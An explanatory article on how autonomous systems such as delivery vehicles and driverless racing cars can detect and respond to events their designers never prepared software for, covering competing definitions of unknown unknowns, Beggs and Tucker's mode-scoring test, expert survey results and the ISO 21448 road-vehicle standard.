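# Known and unknown unknowns in autonomous systems: handling events for which no software was prepared

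## What it means to have no software for an event

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them with little or no help from people. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and the computers that steer spacecraft. Designers try to predict the events such a machine will encounter and write software for each, but they never cover everything. Engineers therefore distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A known unknown is an event that the designers thought might happen and prepared software for, without knowing when it would come or in exactly what form. An unknown unknown is an event that they did not expect and for which no software exists. The practical problem is how a running machine can notice an unknown unknown and what it can safely do next.

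*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an unmanned delivery vehicle that is driving along a narrow route through a plant yard when it comes to a large object its software cannot identify. The object may be an empty cardboard box that the wind has blown over, or a machine part weighing half a tonne.

Suppose the developers have written code for a closed gate (stop, request that it open, wait) and for a pedestrian (stop, give way, drive on). Each of these is a handler, meaning code written in advance for one kind of event. No handler matches the object in the yard, so the vehicle falls back on its default response, which is whatever it does when no handler applies. Every machine has a default response, even if nobody chose it. If the developers never considered the matter, the program may keep carrying out its last command.

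A more careful team prepares a fallback, a reduced behaviour for when normal operation cannot continue, such as moving at walking pace or pulling over. For automated road vehicles, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. A stopped vehicle can still cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance in a narrow lane.

The designers will also have defined an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work: approved lanes, daylight and speeds below a certain limit. They can test whether the vehicle has left this domain because they set its limits. The object in the yard is harder to test for because it appears while the vehicle is within all of those limits, yet there is no software for it.

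### Definitions that turn on software

*Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour* (Beggs and Tucker, 2014) studies controllers that switch between several models of the world as conditions change, and gives working definitions of known and unknown unknowns. An event is a known unknown if the designers knew that it might happen, knew its approximate form, and provided software to handle it. It is an unknown unknown if they did not expect it and have no software for it. In a race between driverless cars, for example, another car joining after the start is a known unknown. The designers cannot say which car will join or when, but they can write a routine that adds a competitor to the list and fills in the details once it appears.

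The definitions depend on two separate questions, whether the designers expected the event and whether software for it exists. The answers usually match, but not always. The yard vehicle's developers may have discussed windblown rubbish and decided not to write software for it because the yard staff would clear it away. Or a routine for steering around parked forklifts may happen to handle an object they never imagined. Beggs and Tucker have no name for either case. The running vehicle cannot distinguish a deliberate omission from a complete surprise, but an accident investigator would treat them very differently.

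By the late 1960s, American defence contractors were already sorting the technical problems of new weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns, often enough that the industry shortened the second term to "unk-unks". The phrase reached the general public in February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it at a press briefing when asked about Iraq and weapons of mass destruction. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld says he first heard a variant of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on ballistic missiles. The commission's members worried that some intelligence briefers took a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened. An engineer can make the same mistake by taking a silent alarm as proof that nothing is wrong, when the alarm has no sensor for the problem.

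Rumsfeld's categories concern only knowledge. His known unknown is a gap that someone is aware of, whether or not they do anything about it. Beggs and Tucker added software to the definition, so an engineer can check whether an event fits it by reading the code.

Rumsfeld also spoke of known knowns, which are plain facts. The remaining combination is the unknown known, which Amanda Simpson, a former head of research and technology at Airbus Americas, discusses in a column for Aerospace America. She defines it as knowledge and assumptions that exist somewhere in an organisation without anyone recognising or fully understanding them. Her examples include the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after people had raised concerns about launching on such a cold morning, and the Mars Climate Orbiter, which failed to reach orbit in 1999 because the teams assumed they were all using the same units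 and overlooked a conversion.

In the Challenger case, someone said what they knew and the organisation set it aside, whereas with the Orbiter, each team presumably knew its own units and nobody compared them. In both cases, more imagination would not have helped, because people in the organisation already knew the relevant facts. Simpson's remedies are therefore organisational: recording why a decision was made as well as what it was, bringing in independent reviewers, and making specialists from different fields talk to each other. When an autonomous machine fails on an unknown known, somebody could have written the handler, so an inquiry should ask why the knowledge never reached the people who write the software.

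### Whose ignorance?

The discussion so far has covered what the designers know, which may differ from what the running system can recognise. Marron and colleagues include both in a formal definition of "unexpected". An object, event or state is unexpected for a given system if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or if it has one but cannot match the particular instance to it at run time. The first failure occurs when a developer never thought of cardboard boxes. The second can occur when rain on the camera lens prevents the system from recognising a box, even if the developer wrote an excellent handler for boxes.

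Researchers on self-adaptive systems, which is software that monitors itself and changes its own configuration while running, tend to focus on the system's abilities. *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Dusparic and Cardozo, 2021) calls a situation a known unknown if the system has never experienced it but has some mechanism to reason about and react to it, such as learning or bringing in a human. An unknown unknown is a situation that neither the system nor its designers foresaw. This definition of a known unknown is broader than Beggs and Tucker's because nobody needs to have known the event's approximate form, as long as the system has some way of working on it.

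These terms have an even narrower meaning in machine learning, where the system is typically a classifier, a program that takes an input such as a photograph and returns a label and a confidence score. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) uses "known unknowns" for cases where the score is low and "unknown unknowns" for cases where the classifier is confident and wrong. Confident errors are hard to find because people usually check the cases with low scores, which steers them away from the mistakes that matter most.

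In a paid game, workers on a crowdsourcing site submitted web pages that they thought would fool a classifier. They earned up to 50 cents a page, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its mistake. For a hate-speech classifier, 27% of the submitted pages exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages that checkers drew at random from evenly spaced bands of confidence. For an adult-content classifier, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In about a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence.

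In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) explain how such errors can arise. If every dog in the training set is black and every cat is white or brown, a classifier can separate the two perfectly by colour alone. Such a classifier would label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Because the confidence score does not reveal the mistake, their method chooses which cases to send to an "oracle", an outside source of correct labels. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* adopts the same definition and describes the routine for easier cases, in which a person checks a photo only when the model is unsure whether it shows a cat.

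The plant yard example shows how much these usages differ. If the vehicle's camera software labels a steel crate "plastic bag" with a score of 0.98, a machine-learning researcher would call that an unknown unknown. By Beggs and Tucker's definitions, the software may be entirely in place, because the developers foresaw bags and a handler for them exists, even though that handler now drives the vehicle into the crate. If instead no label scores above 0.3 and the vehicle carries a learning routine for unfamiliar obstacles, Dusparic and Cardozo would count the object as a known unknown. By Beggs and Tucker's definitions, the classification depends on whether a routine for unfamiliar things in general counts as software for this object.

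For the design of a whole machine, a confident error is worse than a low score. A low score can at least trigger a default response, but an error with a high score triggers the wrong handler.

### What the researchers in the field believe

Experts disagree about whether a machine can cope at all with events its designers did not foresee. For *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021) surveyed specialists in two stages. The first, with 54 participants, covered current practice and found that respondents most often define uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. The second, with 51, dealt with unanticipated change. Most of its respondents filled in a paper questionnaire at one of the field's 2019 conferences or at a seminar in Japan in January 2020, and 14 more experts took part by invitation.

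The questionnaire asked respondents whether self-adapting systems can deal only with anticipated changes. Fifteen agreed and 36 disagreed. Hezavehi and colleagues then sorted the written explanations by the reason given.

| Answer | Ground given | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Agree: only anticipated changes | The system cannot monitor a change that nobody anticipated | 9 |
| Agree: only anticipated changes | The system cannot adapt to a change it was not built for | 6 |
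| Disagree | Proposes a way to do it, such as learning | 23 |
| Disagree | Such systems ought to be able to, as a matter of principle | 7 |
| Disagree | It depends on the kind, extent or frequency of the change | 6 |

Seventy-one per cent is a clear majority, but the group was small, and its members work on self-adaptation and have reason to be hopeful about it. Seven of the 36 were stating an aspiration, and one of those seven added that the field had not reached the goal. The respondents' explanations are more useful than the totals. To detect a change that nobody had anticipated, they suggested that a system watch for parameters that drift from their normal values, consequences of the change, mismatches between its internal model and its observations, and odd patterns in its history, with five mentions each. Four mentioned finding that no rule matched. In response to the change, nine would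 adapt existing actions, four would have the system put together new ones, and three would use a default action, which Hezavehi and colleagues describe as fail-safe and over-conservative.

The two camps also overlap more than one would expect from the totals. One respondent said that a system cannot adapt to changes for which it was not built and needs "software evolution" instead. The analysis lists this remark both as a reason to agree and as an approach to unanticipated change. Whether the remark is pessimistic depends on whether the developers who later rewrite the software count as part of the system. Another respondent pointed out that the answer depends on the reaction one has in mind: "If the reaction is always the same, then any change can be considered".

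Respondents named learning more often than any other technique, and interest has since moved towards generative models. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a research roadmap, argues that these models could significantly improve self-adaptive systems. *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* (2026) warns that language models also introduce new sources of uncertainty.

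### Rules for events that nobody listed

Marron and colleagues took the optimistic side in January 2020, a year before the survey appeared. They begin by conceding the pessimists' premise that designers will always miss something, and they give five reasons why.

New objects and machines will appear after the system is in use, and its owners may not install the updates that deal with them, if there are any. Developers working to a budget leave out unlikely events on purpose and count on people nearby to help. A successful product spreads to places its developers have never seen. The surroundings contain so many actors and variables that no test can cover every combination, and two events that the designers overlooked may happen together. Attackers also look for whatever the developers did not prepare for.

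Deliberate omission differs from the others because the developers know about the event and only its handler is missing. Combinations remain a problem, and *Mitigating Uncertainty Interactions in GenAI-based Adaptive Systems* still treats the interaction of several uncertainties as something designers must learn to manage. The lists of foreseen events also do not come from a very systematic search. Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, observe that practitioners often rely on intuition and on experience with similar systems. A list compiled that way is likely to omit the same events that were overlooked in earlier systems.

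Marron and colleagues conclude from this that designers should prepare responses that do not depend on a list. People can respond this way. A photograph from Japan in 2011 shows motorists who have just met a tsunami wave turning their cars round and driving off, which presumably few of them had ever practised. The software equivalent is an abstract rule, such as "When sensing danger, get away" or "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". To make such a rule run, developers also supply one component that sorts sensor readings into classes like "danger" or "not understood", and another that translates the reaction for the particular machine. Slowing down means reducing speed for a car on a motorway, but it may mean an immediate stop for a vehicle on a factory floor. To get away, a car in a city street may make a U-turn, while the factory vehicle just reverses.

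Slowing down gives the yard vehicle time, which it can use to probe the object. It could photograph the object, look for similar images on the internet, and nudge it gently with an arm or with its own body. If the object turns out to be an empty box, the vehicle can push it aside. If not, it can drive around or call for help. Marron and colleagues point out that probing may need sensors and actuators that the vehicle's ordinary deliveries don't, and someone has to decide to pay for them before the need arises. The software also has to make each device available to any part of the program, so that a routine for examining a box, for example, can use the navigation camera.

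They use "self-reflection" to mean that a system tracks its own state and history and uses both in its decisions. A fly at a window pane keeps trying the same way out, but a robot should be able to recognize that it has been in this position before and that its last action did not work. They cite a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fell over at a 2015 competition when it tried to step out of a vehicle that was still moving. Checking whether it was still moving forward, or whether it was shaking, might have prevented the fall, and neither check requires anyone to have foreseen that particular accident.

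Asking for help is standard practice in system design, but Marron and colleagues think that unforeseen events make it harder. Designers must decide in advance whom the machine should contact, whether that helper should be at a distant control centre or nearby, what skills the helper needs and what information the machine should send. Because the machine may not detect that it is in trouble, a passer-by should be able to warn it of danger ahead, and a control centre should be able to override it. If it is stuck and out of contact, even a printed sticker naming its owner may be enough for a stranger to act on.

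Other suggestions give the machine more to draw on. It can copy others. For example, a car that finds its own lane empty and the next one full of queuing traffic should probably join the queue, because the empty lane is likely to be closed ahead. The machine can also have responsibilities beyond its task. A driverless taxi that cannot finish a trip should find its passenger a train or another cab, as a person would for a visiting friend, rather than just cancel the trip.

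The list came from conversations with scientists and professionals and a workshop for students, not from experiments, and Marron and colleagues call it preliminary. Still, the reasoning behind it resolves part of the dispute in the survey. To write a handler for cardboard boxes, a developer has to think of cardboard boxes, but to write the rule about slowing down, a developer only has to accept that the software will someday encounter something it cannot interpret. The six respondents who said that a system cannot adapt to what it was not built for are right about handlers. They are also right about general responses in the sense that someone has to build them, but that person does not have to foresee the event.

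In Beggs and Tucker's definition, "software to handle the event" must therefore mean a specific handler. If a general response counted, a system with a single catch-all line of code would have no unknown unknowns, and the term would be useless.

The other nine's objection is harder to answer. A rule that begins "when you cannot understand what is happening" runs only if the software can detect that it does not understand. A mismatch between prediction and measurement can signal this, as can uniformly low scores, but the white dog produces neither. A general response therefore covers unforeseen events that disturb something the machine measures but misses those that appear normal.

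A general response such as slowing down does not get a parcel delivered, and many of the survey's optimists hoped for machines that could work out new and useful behaviour on the spot. The distinction between handlers and general responses does not settle whether machines can do this, and the demand for proof makes the hope harder to satisfy. Asked what makes uncertainty difficult to handle in safety-critical systems, 44 of the 51 respondents chose the problem of providing assurances that a system will meet its goals. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2021), in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems*, likewise say that engineers must be able to assure customers and regulators that a system will behave safely even in high-risk situations "that were never even thought about previously".

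A fixed rule has the advantage that engineers can test it before the vehicle leaves the factory, whereas a behaviour the machine has just composed is untested. But they have to test the rule in every kind of place where it might take effect. For example, stopping immediately when the vehicle can't interpret its surroundings is sensible in a plant yard but dangerous on a level crossing.

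## A formal test for unforeseen events: the robotic racing car

Beggs and Tucker show how to detect unforeseen events by calculation, using a driverless racing car as their example. The designers list the ways the car can operate and mark which of them can hold at the same time. As it drives, the car scores how well each way of operating fits its latest data. A pattern of scores that conflicts with what the designers marked as possible suggests that the car has met something nobody planned for.

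### Five modes

A mode is a way of operating with its own data, objectives, algorithms and model of the world. Programmers split a complicated system into modes because each mathematical model of the system holds only within limits.

The racing car starts in a clear-track mode. No other car is close, so the software can treat its rivals as points moving round the circuit. The car accelerates as hard as it can, takes corners at the fastest safe speed and plans when to refuel. Once another car comes within a set distance, the software switches to the near-cars mode. This mode also needs the neighbours' velocities, accelerations and sizes, and perhaps notes on how they drive, such as which rival always tries to block. The car tries to avoid a collision and to overtake if possible. In the crash-course mode, a collision is a real danger and the exact shapes of the cars matter. If the car cannot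 avoid a crash, it should choose the least damaging kind. For example, two cars touching side on may do less damage than two cars touching wheel to wheel.

Beggs and Tucker remark that three modes might be enough to win a race, but these modes don't cover every situation. If the car comes to rest undamaged on the grass verge, the programmers have to add an off-track mode, which returns it to the circuit while keeping it away from the traffic. If an instrument then fails, they add a faulty-instruments mode, in which the car slows down, avoids the others and pulls onto the verge. To detect a bad speedometer, the software compares its reading with how quickly objects beside the track go past. Beggs and Tucker cite the airliner that crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Investigators found that ice crystals had probably blocked its airspeed probes, after which the readings disagreed and the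 autopilot disconnected.

They class the first three modes as normal and the last two, in which the car is recovering from an error, as exceptional. In this example, leaving the track and losing an instrument were unknown unknowns until somebody wrote a mode for each.

### Scoring the modes

When the clear-track mode is in control, a component of it called the monitor gives every mode, including the clear-track mode, a score between 0 and 1. Beggs and Tucker write this score as P_α(β, x, o), where α is the mode in control, β is the mode being scored, x is the data α currently holds about the world, and o is α's standing orders, such as a target lap time.

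The designers also fix two thresholds, p_low and p_high. A mode that scores above p_high describes the situation well, and one that scores between p_low and p_high describes it adequately. A mode that scores between 0 and p_low provides some information about the situation, but not enough to rely on. A score of 0 means the mode is incompatible with the data.

There is no general recipe for P. Beggs and Tucker say it should reflect how well the data serve the mode's objectives and whether the data are consistent and accurate, which are separate properties. If a model predicts a temperature between 23.1 and 23.2 degrees and the thermometer gives 23.4 to 23.5, the two are inconsistent, but the prediction is accurate enough for a system that only needs the temperature to the nearest degree. If a model predicts a value between −450 and 900 and the instrument gives 2 to 4, the two are consistent,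 but the prediction is useless. Inconsistency is more worrying for detecting unforeseen events, because the sensor may have worn out or lost its calibration, or the equations may no longer apply.

While the mode in control scores above p_high, the car stays in that mode. Otherwise, the monitor calculates the scores of the other modes, and a second component, the supervisor, decides whether to switch.

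### Drawing the modes

The designers draw a diagram showing which modes can hold at the same time. Each mode is a point, and a line joins two points if the car could be in both modes at once. Clear track and near cars are joined, for example, because a rival at the edge of the set distance fits both descriptions. If three modes can all hold at once, the designers fill in the triangle between them, and for four they fill in a solid tetrahedron. Mathematicians call such an object a simplicial complex. An ordinary network of points and lines cannot distinguish three modes that overlap only in pairs from three that can all hold together.

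The scores then place the car somewhere in the diagram. The software discards every mode that scores p_low or less and gives each remaining mode β a weight:

weight of β = (P(β) − p_low) ÷ (the sum of P(γ) − p_low over all modes γ that score above p_low)

The weights add up to 1, and they determine the car's position the way weights on a seesaw determine its balance point. The car is at a mode's point when that mode has all the weight, and halfway between two modes' points when each has half.

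Suppose the threshold p_low is 0.3 and clear track scores 0.5, near cars 0.4 and off track 0.1, while the other two modes score 0. Only clear track and near cars exceed the threshold, by 0.2 and 0.1, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. This puts the car a third of the way along the line from clear track to near cars. The supervisor could choose the mode with the highest score, which is clear track. It could also compare the car's last few positions on the line and switch to near cars if they are moving that way. Switching takes time and can lose information, so it is better to pick a mode that the car will stay in for a while.

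The formula can fail in two ways, and the table shows an example of each.

| Clear track | Near cars | Off track | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | A position on an existing line |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | None | Partiality: no mode is adequate |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | Contradiction: no line joins the two modes |

In the partiality case, no score exceeds 0.3, so the formula would divide zero by zero. In the contradiction case, the formula gives a result, but it places the car halfway along a line between clear track and off track. The designers never drew that line because a car cannot be on the circuit and on the grass at once. The same exception occurs if three modes score above p_low and the designers drew the sides of the triangle between them but left the middle empty.

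### Why these patterns point to a gap in the design

The designers aim to give the car at least one adequate mode for every situation it can get into. If no mode is adequate, the car is in a situation they did not anticipate. This might happen if a shallow flood across the circuit makes the car slide in a way that none of the five models predicts.

Contradictory sensor readings point to a combination of conditions that the designers did not cover. Suppose a lorry has spilled a load of turf over the asphalt. The positioning system places the car in the middle of the track, but the grip measured at the wheels is that of wet grass. The designers wrote a mode for each reading, but none for the two together.

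Beggs and Tucker say only that the exceptions give "a good indication" of an unknown unknown, and exceptions can have other causes. A badly written P can produce either pattern on an ordinary lap. Designers may also leave out a line on purpose. In Beggs and Tucker's example, the clear-track and near-cars modes check for faulty instruments but the crash-course mode does not, because a car about to crash has more urgent problems. If the designers therefore left out the line between crash course and faulty instruments, an exception there would indicate a case they had already considered and decided not to include.

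### When no mode fits

The car is moving when the formula fails, so it still needs a mode to drive it. Because p_low is greater than zero, a mode can fall short of a reasonable description without being completely wrong, so the supervisor can choose the best of the poor modes. If the scores are 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1, that is clear track, with 0.25.

This choice is dangerous because the car normally drives as fast as it can in clear-track mode. Beggs and Tucker therefore suggest that designers also give each mode a safety strategy, written on the assumption that the mode may be wrong. Under this strategy, a car in clear-track mode might drive slowly and leave extra room on every side.

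The scores are also less trustworthy at this level because nobody intended the system to run there, so a difference between 0.25 and 0.2 may mean nothing. Beggs and Tucker suggest favouring modes close to the last one that worked, with closeness measured by the fewest lines between two points in the diagram. If the car was last in the near-cars mode, the supervisor might keep it there despite the slightly lower score. Another option is to switch to a coarser mode. For example, a team could split the clear-track mode into wet and dry versions but keep the original for when it is unclear which applies.

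If the car does not soon return to a mode it recognises, the system should alert people or another system. These measures, like the rule about slowing down in the plant yard, do not require anyone to have foreseen the flood.

### The unidentified aircraft

Beggs and Tucker illustrate contradictions with a military aircraft that picks up a new contact on its radar. The contact may be a hostile warplane or a civilian airliner, and there is too little data to tell which. The software has a mode for each, with no line joining the two. Suppose hostile scores 0.5 and civilian 0.4, again with p_low at 0.3. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the contact cannot be both.

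The problem here is a lack of information, not a strange event in the sky. The designers evidently did not plan for this doubt, or they would have drawn the line. Beggs and Tucker grant that a committee of enquiry could fairly say the designers should have done so, but that is little help at the time. The exception should immediately trigger requests for more data and alert a human. Meanwhile, the aircraft has to do something, and Beggs and Tucker describe four options.

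*Hawk* chooses the mode with the higher score and acts on it fully. The software might choose a mode because the contact is not on a commercial flight path, and then fire its missiles.

*Dove* also takes the higher score and so treats the contact as hostile. But it runs the hostile mode under its safety strategy, where the obvious order is not to fire.

*Fail-safe* changes the scoring. The designers write P so that hostile must score less than civilian whenever civilian scores above p_low. The civilian mode then always has the highest score in a doubtful case. Beggs and Tucker object to their own proposal. They point out that engineers who rig the scores this way have already thought of a contact that might be civilian or hostile, and ask why those engineers did not write the code for it.

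*Consensus* starts during design, when the team responsible for each mode specifies what orders the aircraft should follow if the evidence points to their mode but the mode may not apply. The civilian team might say that the aircraft should not fire, and the hostile team that it should take evasive action. Whichever mode takes control then receives both orders.

The test makes no difference under hawk, because the aircraft would have fired on the same scores if no exception had occurred. The objection to fail-safe applies less to dove and consensus, because a team can say what its mode should do when it is wrongly in control without knowing which other mode it will be confused with. Consensus relies on the teams' answers being compatible. They are compatible here, because an aircraft can hold its fire and turn away at the same time, but if one team had answered "climb" and the other "descend",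 somebody would still have had to choose.

### Observed and unobserved surprises

Beggs and Tucker call the events that their exceptions reveal *observed* unknown unknowns. The qualification matters because P works only from the data in x. Suppose the car is on an empty straight and a wheel nut that no sensor monitors is working loose. The position, speed and distances are all as the model predicts, and the clear-track mode scores 0.9. That is above any sensible p_high, so the software does not calculate the other scores, and neither exception fires. Calculating them would not raise an exception either, because clear track would receive all the weight and the car would sit exactly on that mode's point, which is a legitimate position.

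The loose nut may become observable later, when the wheel starts to wobble and the car drifts from its predicted path. Beggs and Tucker give the similar example of a pool of oil on the track. A car that measures only distances and speeds has no evidence of the oil until it skids, when there may be little time left to respond.

A failed sensor can hide an event for longer. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) describes sensors that stick at one reading, are off by a fixed amount, or drift further from the true value over time. A speedometer that sticks at 118 kilometres an hour on a straight where the car should be doing 118 causes no inconsistency. *Regret Dominates Surprise* (2026) criticises an earlier design, which changes modes when its data are surprising, for giving no safety signal if a sensor freezes. The racing car's comparison with trackside objects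 would catch the frozen speedometer once the car braked, because it provides a second, independent measurement. But the programmers added that check only after they had thought of faulty instruments.

An event can also be present in the data without affecting the scores. Beggs and Tucker (2021), in *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions*, give an example with two toy racing cars, each in its own slot. The cars can collide only at a chicane where the track narrows, so a waiting mode stops one car while the other goes through. This should keep both cars from being in the chicane together, so the design has no mode for that case. If both cars did enter together, the programs would have both positions in their data but would still classify each car as driving normally along the straight. Beggs and Tucker point out this omission themselves.

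The toy track in their first paper has a similar limitation. Each car has one mode for running freely and one for being near the chicane, and both scores depend only on the car's distance from the chicane. The two scores always add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5, and a line joins the two modes. With p_low at 0.3, neither exception can ever fire, so the example illustrates how a car switches modes but would be useless as an alarm.

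Designers can make P respond to more events by adding sensors, cross-checks or a learned detector for unfamiliar inputs. Each addition turns some unobserved events into observed ones, but designers cannot tell from the exceptions how many unobserved events remain.

### Robust and adequate systems

The test raises the question of whether designers could prove in advance that their modes cover everything. Beggs and Tucker define two degrees of coverage. A system is robust if the supervisor can always choose a mode that scores above p_high, and adequate if it can always choose one above p_low. An adequate system never raises the partiality exception, but it may still raise the contradiction exception, because two modes can both score well without a line between them.

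For some idealised systems, the proof of adequacy takes only a few lines. One example is an aircraft flying over a perfectly smooth globe, with an atlas of m overlapping maps that covers the whole surface. Each map serves as a mode. Mathematicians can assign each point on the globe one weight per map, so that the weights add up to 1 and any map that does not contain the point gets zero. These weights are the scores. Since m numbers that add up to 1 cannot all be smaller than 1/m, the largest score is at least 1/m. If p_low is 1/(m + 1), which is slightly less, some mode always scores above it. With five maps, the best score is at least 0.2 and p_low is about 0.17. Contradictions cannot occur either, because all the maps with a positive score contain the same point and therefore overlap there.

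The proof guarantees less than the word "adequate" suggests, because the threshold shrinks as the number of maps grows. With 99 maps, a score just above 0.01 would pass. Beggs and Tucker note that the dimension of the surface gives a better bound. The larger difficulty is the first step, that the atlas covers the whole globe. A globe has a definite surface, but Beggs and Tucker ask what the equivalent would be for an autonomous vehicle in a city, where nobody has a workable description of every state the vehicle and its surroundings could be in.

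For a real car, engineers can state assumptions about its physics and the reliability of its sensors, then try to prove adequacy from them. The result depends on how good those assumptions are and on P, which the designers wrote themselves. If P always gave the clear-track mode a value of at least 0.4, the system would meet the definition of adequacy with p_low set to 0.3, but this would not make the car any safer.

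Other engineers use "robust" for something weaker. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025), a paper on mobile phone networks, follows earlier work in distinguishing robust systems from "resilient" ones, which can also cope with failures nobody anticipated. It recommends that designers make as few assumptions as possible about the surroundings, keep them very general, and ensure that the system still functions when they turn out to be false. Beggs and Tucker's safety strategies serve that last purpose, since they apply when the assumption of adequacy has failed.

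### Comparison with hybrid automata

The hybrid automaton was already a standard way for engineers to describe machines that mix continuous motion with sudden switches. *Robust Simulation for Hybrid Systems* (2015) describes it as having a finite set of discrete states and, for each state, equations that govern how quantities such as temperature or speed change. An invariant is a condition that must hold while the system stays in a state. A guard is a condition that permits a switch from one state to another, and a reset specifies how the quantities change at the switch. A thermostat is the usual example. In the "heating" state the temperature rises, and when it reaches a set level, a guard permits the switch to "off".

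Both of Beggs and Tucker's exceptions have rough counterparts here. If the invariant fails and no guard holds, the automaton can neither stay in its current state nor move to another, which resembles partiality. If two guards hold at once, it has more than one possible next state, which resembles a contradiction, but the theory permits this and treats it as ordinary ambiguity.

Researchers often rule out both situations to make the mathematics easier. *Formal composition of hybrid systems* (2019) identifies deterministic and nonblocking systems as well-behaved classes. *Monitoring Bounded LTL Properties Using Interval Analysis* (2015) assumes, for simplicity, that guards never overlap and that each invariant is the exact opposite of the guards, so that some guard holds as soon as the invariant fails. These assumptions are reasonable for a thermostat, but in a car that may meet unforeseen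 events, they remove the two signals that something is missing from the design. Beggs and Tucker argue that, because all measurements contain errors, designers should expect uncertainty about which mode applies and build it into the model.

Work on fault diagnosis comes closer to their concern. *An Integrated Framework for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Hybrid Systems* (2013) lets designers add to the automaton an "unknown mode" that stands for every fault they did not anticipate, and *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) does the same for spacecraft. This mode represents partiality in the diagram, but it does not specify how the machine should behave there, because nobody can write the equations of motion for unidentified faults. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* notes that methods which simulate the system from a predictive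 model cannot handle unspecified behaviour. It favours checking whether observations are consistent with a hypothesis, which is also the kind of evidence that feeds into P.

### What the later versions changed

In the 2021 version, every line and filled triangle became a separate mode with its own data and algorithm. A car leaving a straight, for instance, passes through a joint straight-and-curve mode, in which it slows gradually from 120 to 80 kilometres an hour. If a transfer between modes fails, the program cuts the power and the car stops. Because every joint mode needs its own software, a designer who tried to avoid contradictions by declaring that all five racing modes can hold together would need software for all 31 modes in the full diagram.

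Beggs and Tucker also replaced p_low and p_high with a comfort level and a panic level for each mode. When the score of the mode in control falls below the comfort level, the system looks for a larger joint mode to move to. Below the panic level, the search becomes urgent, but the designers no longer guarantee that a transfer will work, because the data may already be too far from what the old mode can handle, so it is better to move early. In the example, the car starts to leave the straight mode when its score falls below 0.9, well above the panic level of 0.6. The model also sets separate thresholds for entering and leaving a joint mode, so that a car on the boundary does not switch back and forth many times a second.

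These refinements weakened the alarm. The 2021 version gives each mode a weight and requires the weights to add up to 1, as on the globe. This is harmless if the modes cover every state. If they do not, an event outside all of them cannot lower every weight at once, because the weights must still add up to 1. This is why two cars in the chicane together would count as two cars on the straight.

Beggs and Tucker (2022), in *The dynamics of belief*, drop that requirement. They use Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, in which a lack of evidence for one option does not count as evidence for another. Someone who knows only that a car has a single colour can be certain that it is either blue or not blue and still have no grounds for believing either. Applied to modes, the theory gives a separate number for how strongly the evidence supports the list as a whole. Ordinary probability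 would fix this number at 1, but Beggs and Tucker allow it to be lower because the list may be incomplete. In their illustration, 0.95 is a green light, 0.85 is a cause for concern, and at 0.65 the whole model may be giving dubious results. The operator sees this number next to the position in the diagram and can judge how far to trust that position. The number depends on evidence, so it would not fall if a wheel nut came loose and no sensor detected it.

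The 2024 version partly addresses the problem of a mode that assesses itself. *On human-centred security* (Beggs, Tucker and Wang, 2024) applies the model to cyber attacks, in which an intruder may have corrupted the software that computes the scores. It proposes a "shadow" mode, a duplicate that receives the same data while the original stays in control. If their logs differ significantly, one of the modes may be faulty or compromised. A separate system can also count how often each mode uses outside resources such as databases, and raise an alarm when the count passes a set limit. Neither check relies on the mode's self-assessment, so both would help a racing car with corrupted software. However, if the original and its shadow read the same frozen speedometer, their logs would match and the fault would go undetected by that comparison.

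All four papers assume that people write the modes before the system runs. In 2022, Beggs and Tucker asked how a system might modify its modes or create new ones in response to an unforeseen situation, and called this an open problem. In their outline, the system would have to generate new possibilities, predict their effects from what it already knows, and test them in controlled experiments. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) also distinguishes retrieving stored knowledge about an obstacle from discovering the knowledge needed for an entirely new situation, and describes combining such abilities with learning from data as a major challenge.

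## The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 and estimates of the unseen

A carmaker cannot prove that its software covers every situation, because nobody can list every state that a car in a city might be in. To justify releasing automated vehicles anyway, carmakers search for dangerous situations, fix the ones they find, and argue from statistics that few remain. The international standard for this work is ISO 21448.

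### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), which engineers shorten to SOTIF, covers harm from a vehicle that works as specified, but whose specification has a gap or whose equipment is not good enough for the task. An example is a working camera that cannot pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that goes dead.

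ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency. It may lie in the specification, for example if the designers left out an uncommon road sign, so the software cannot process it, or in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. ISO notes that either kind of weakness can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life. If nobody thought of the uncommon sign, it is an unknown unknown in Beggs and Tucker's sense.

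A weakness does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, a car on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and its automatic emergency braking slows it sharply. The weakness is the inaccurate recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. Several conditions may have to occur together, and they may build up gradually.

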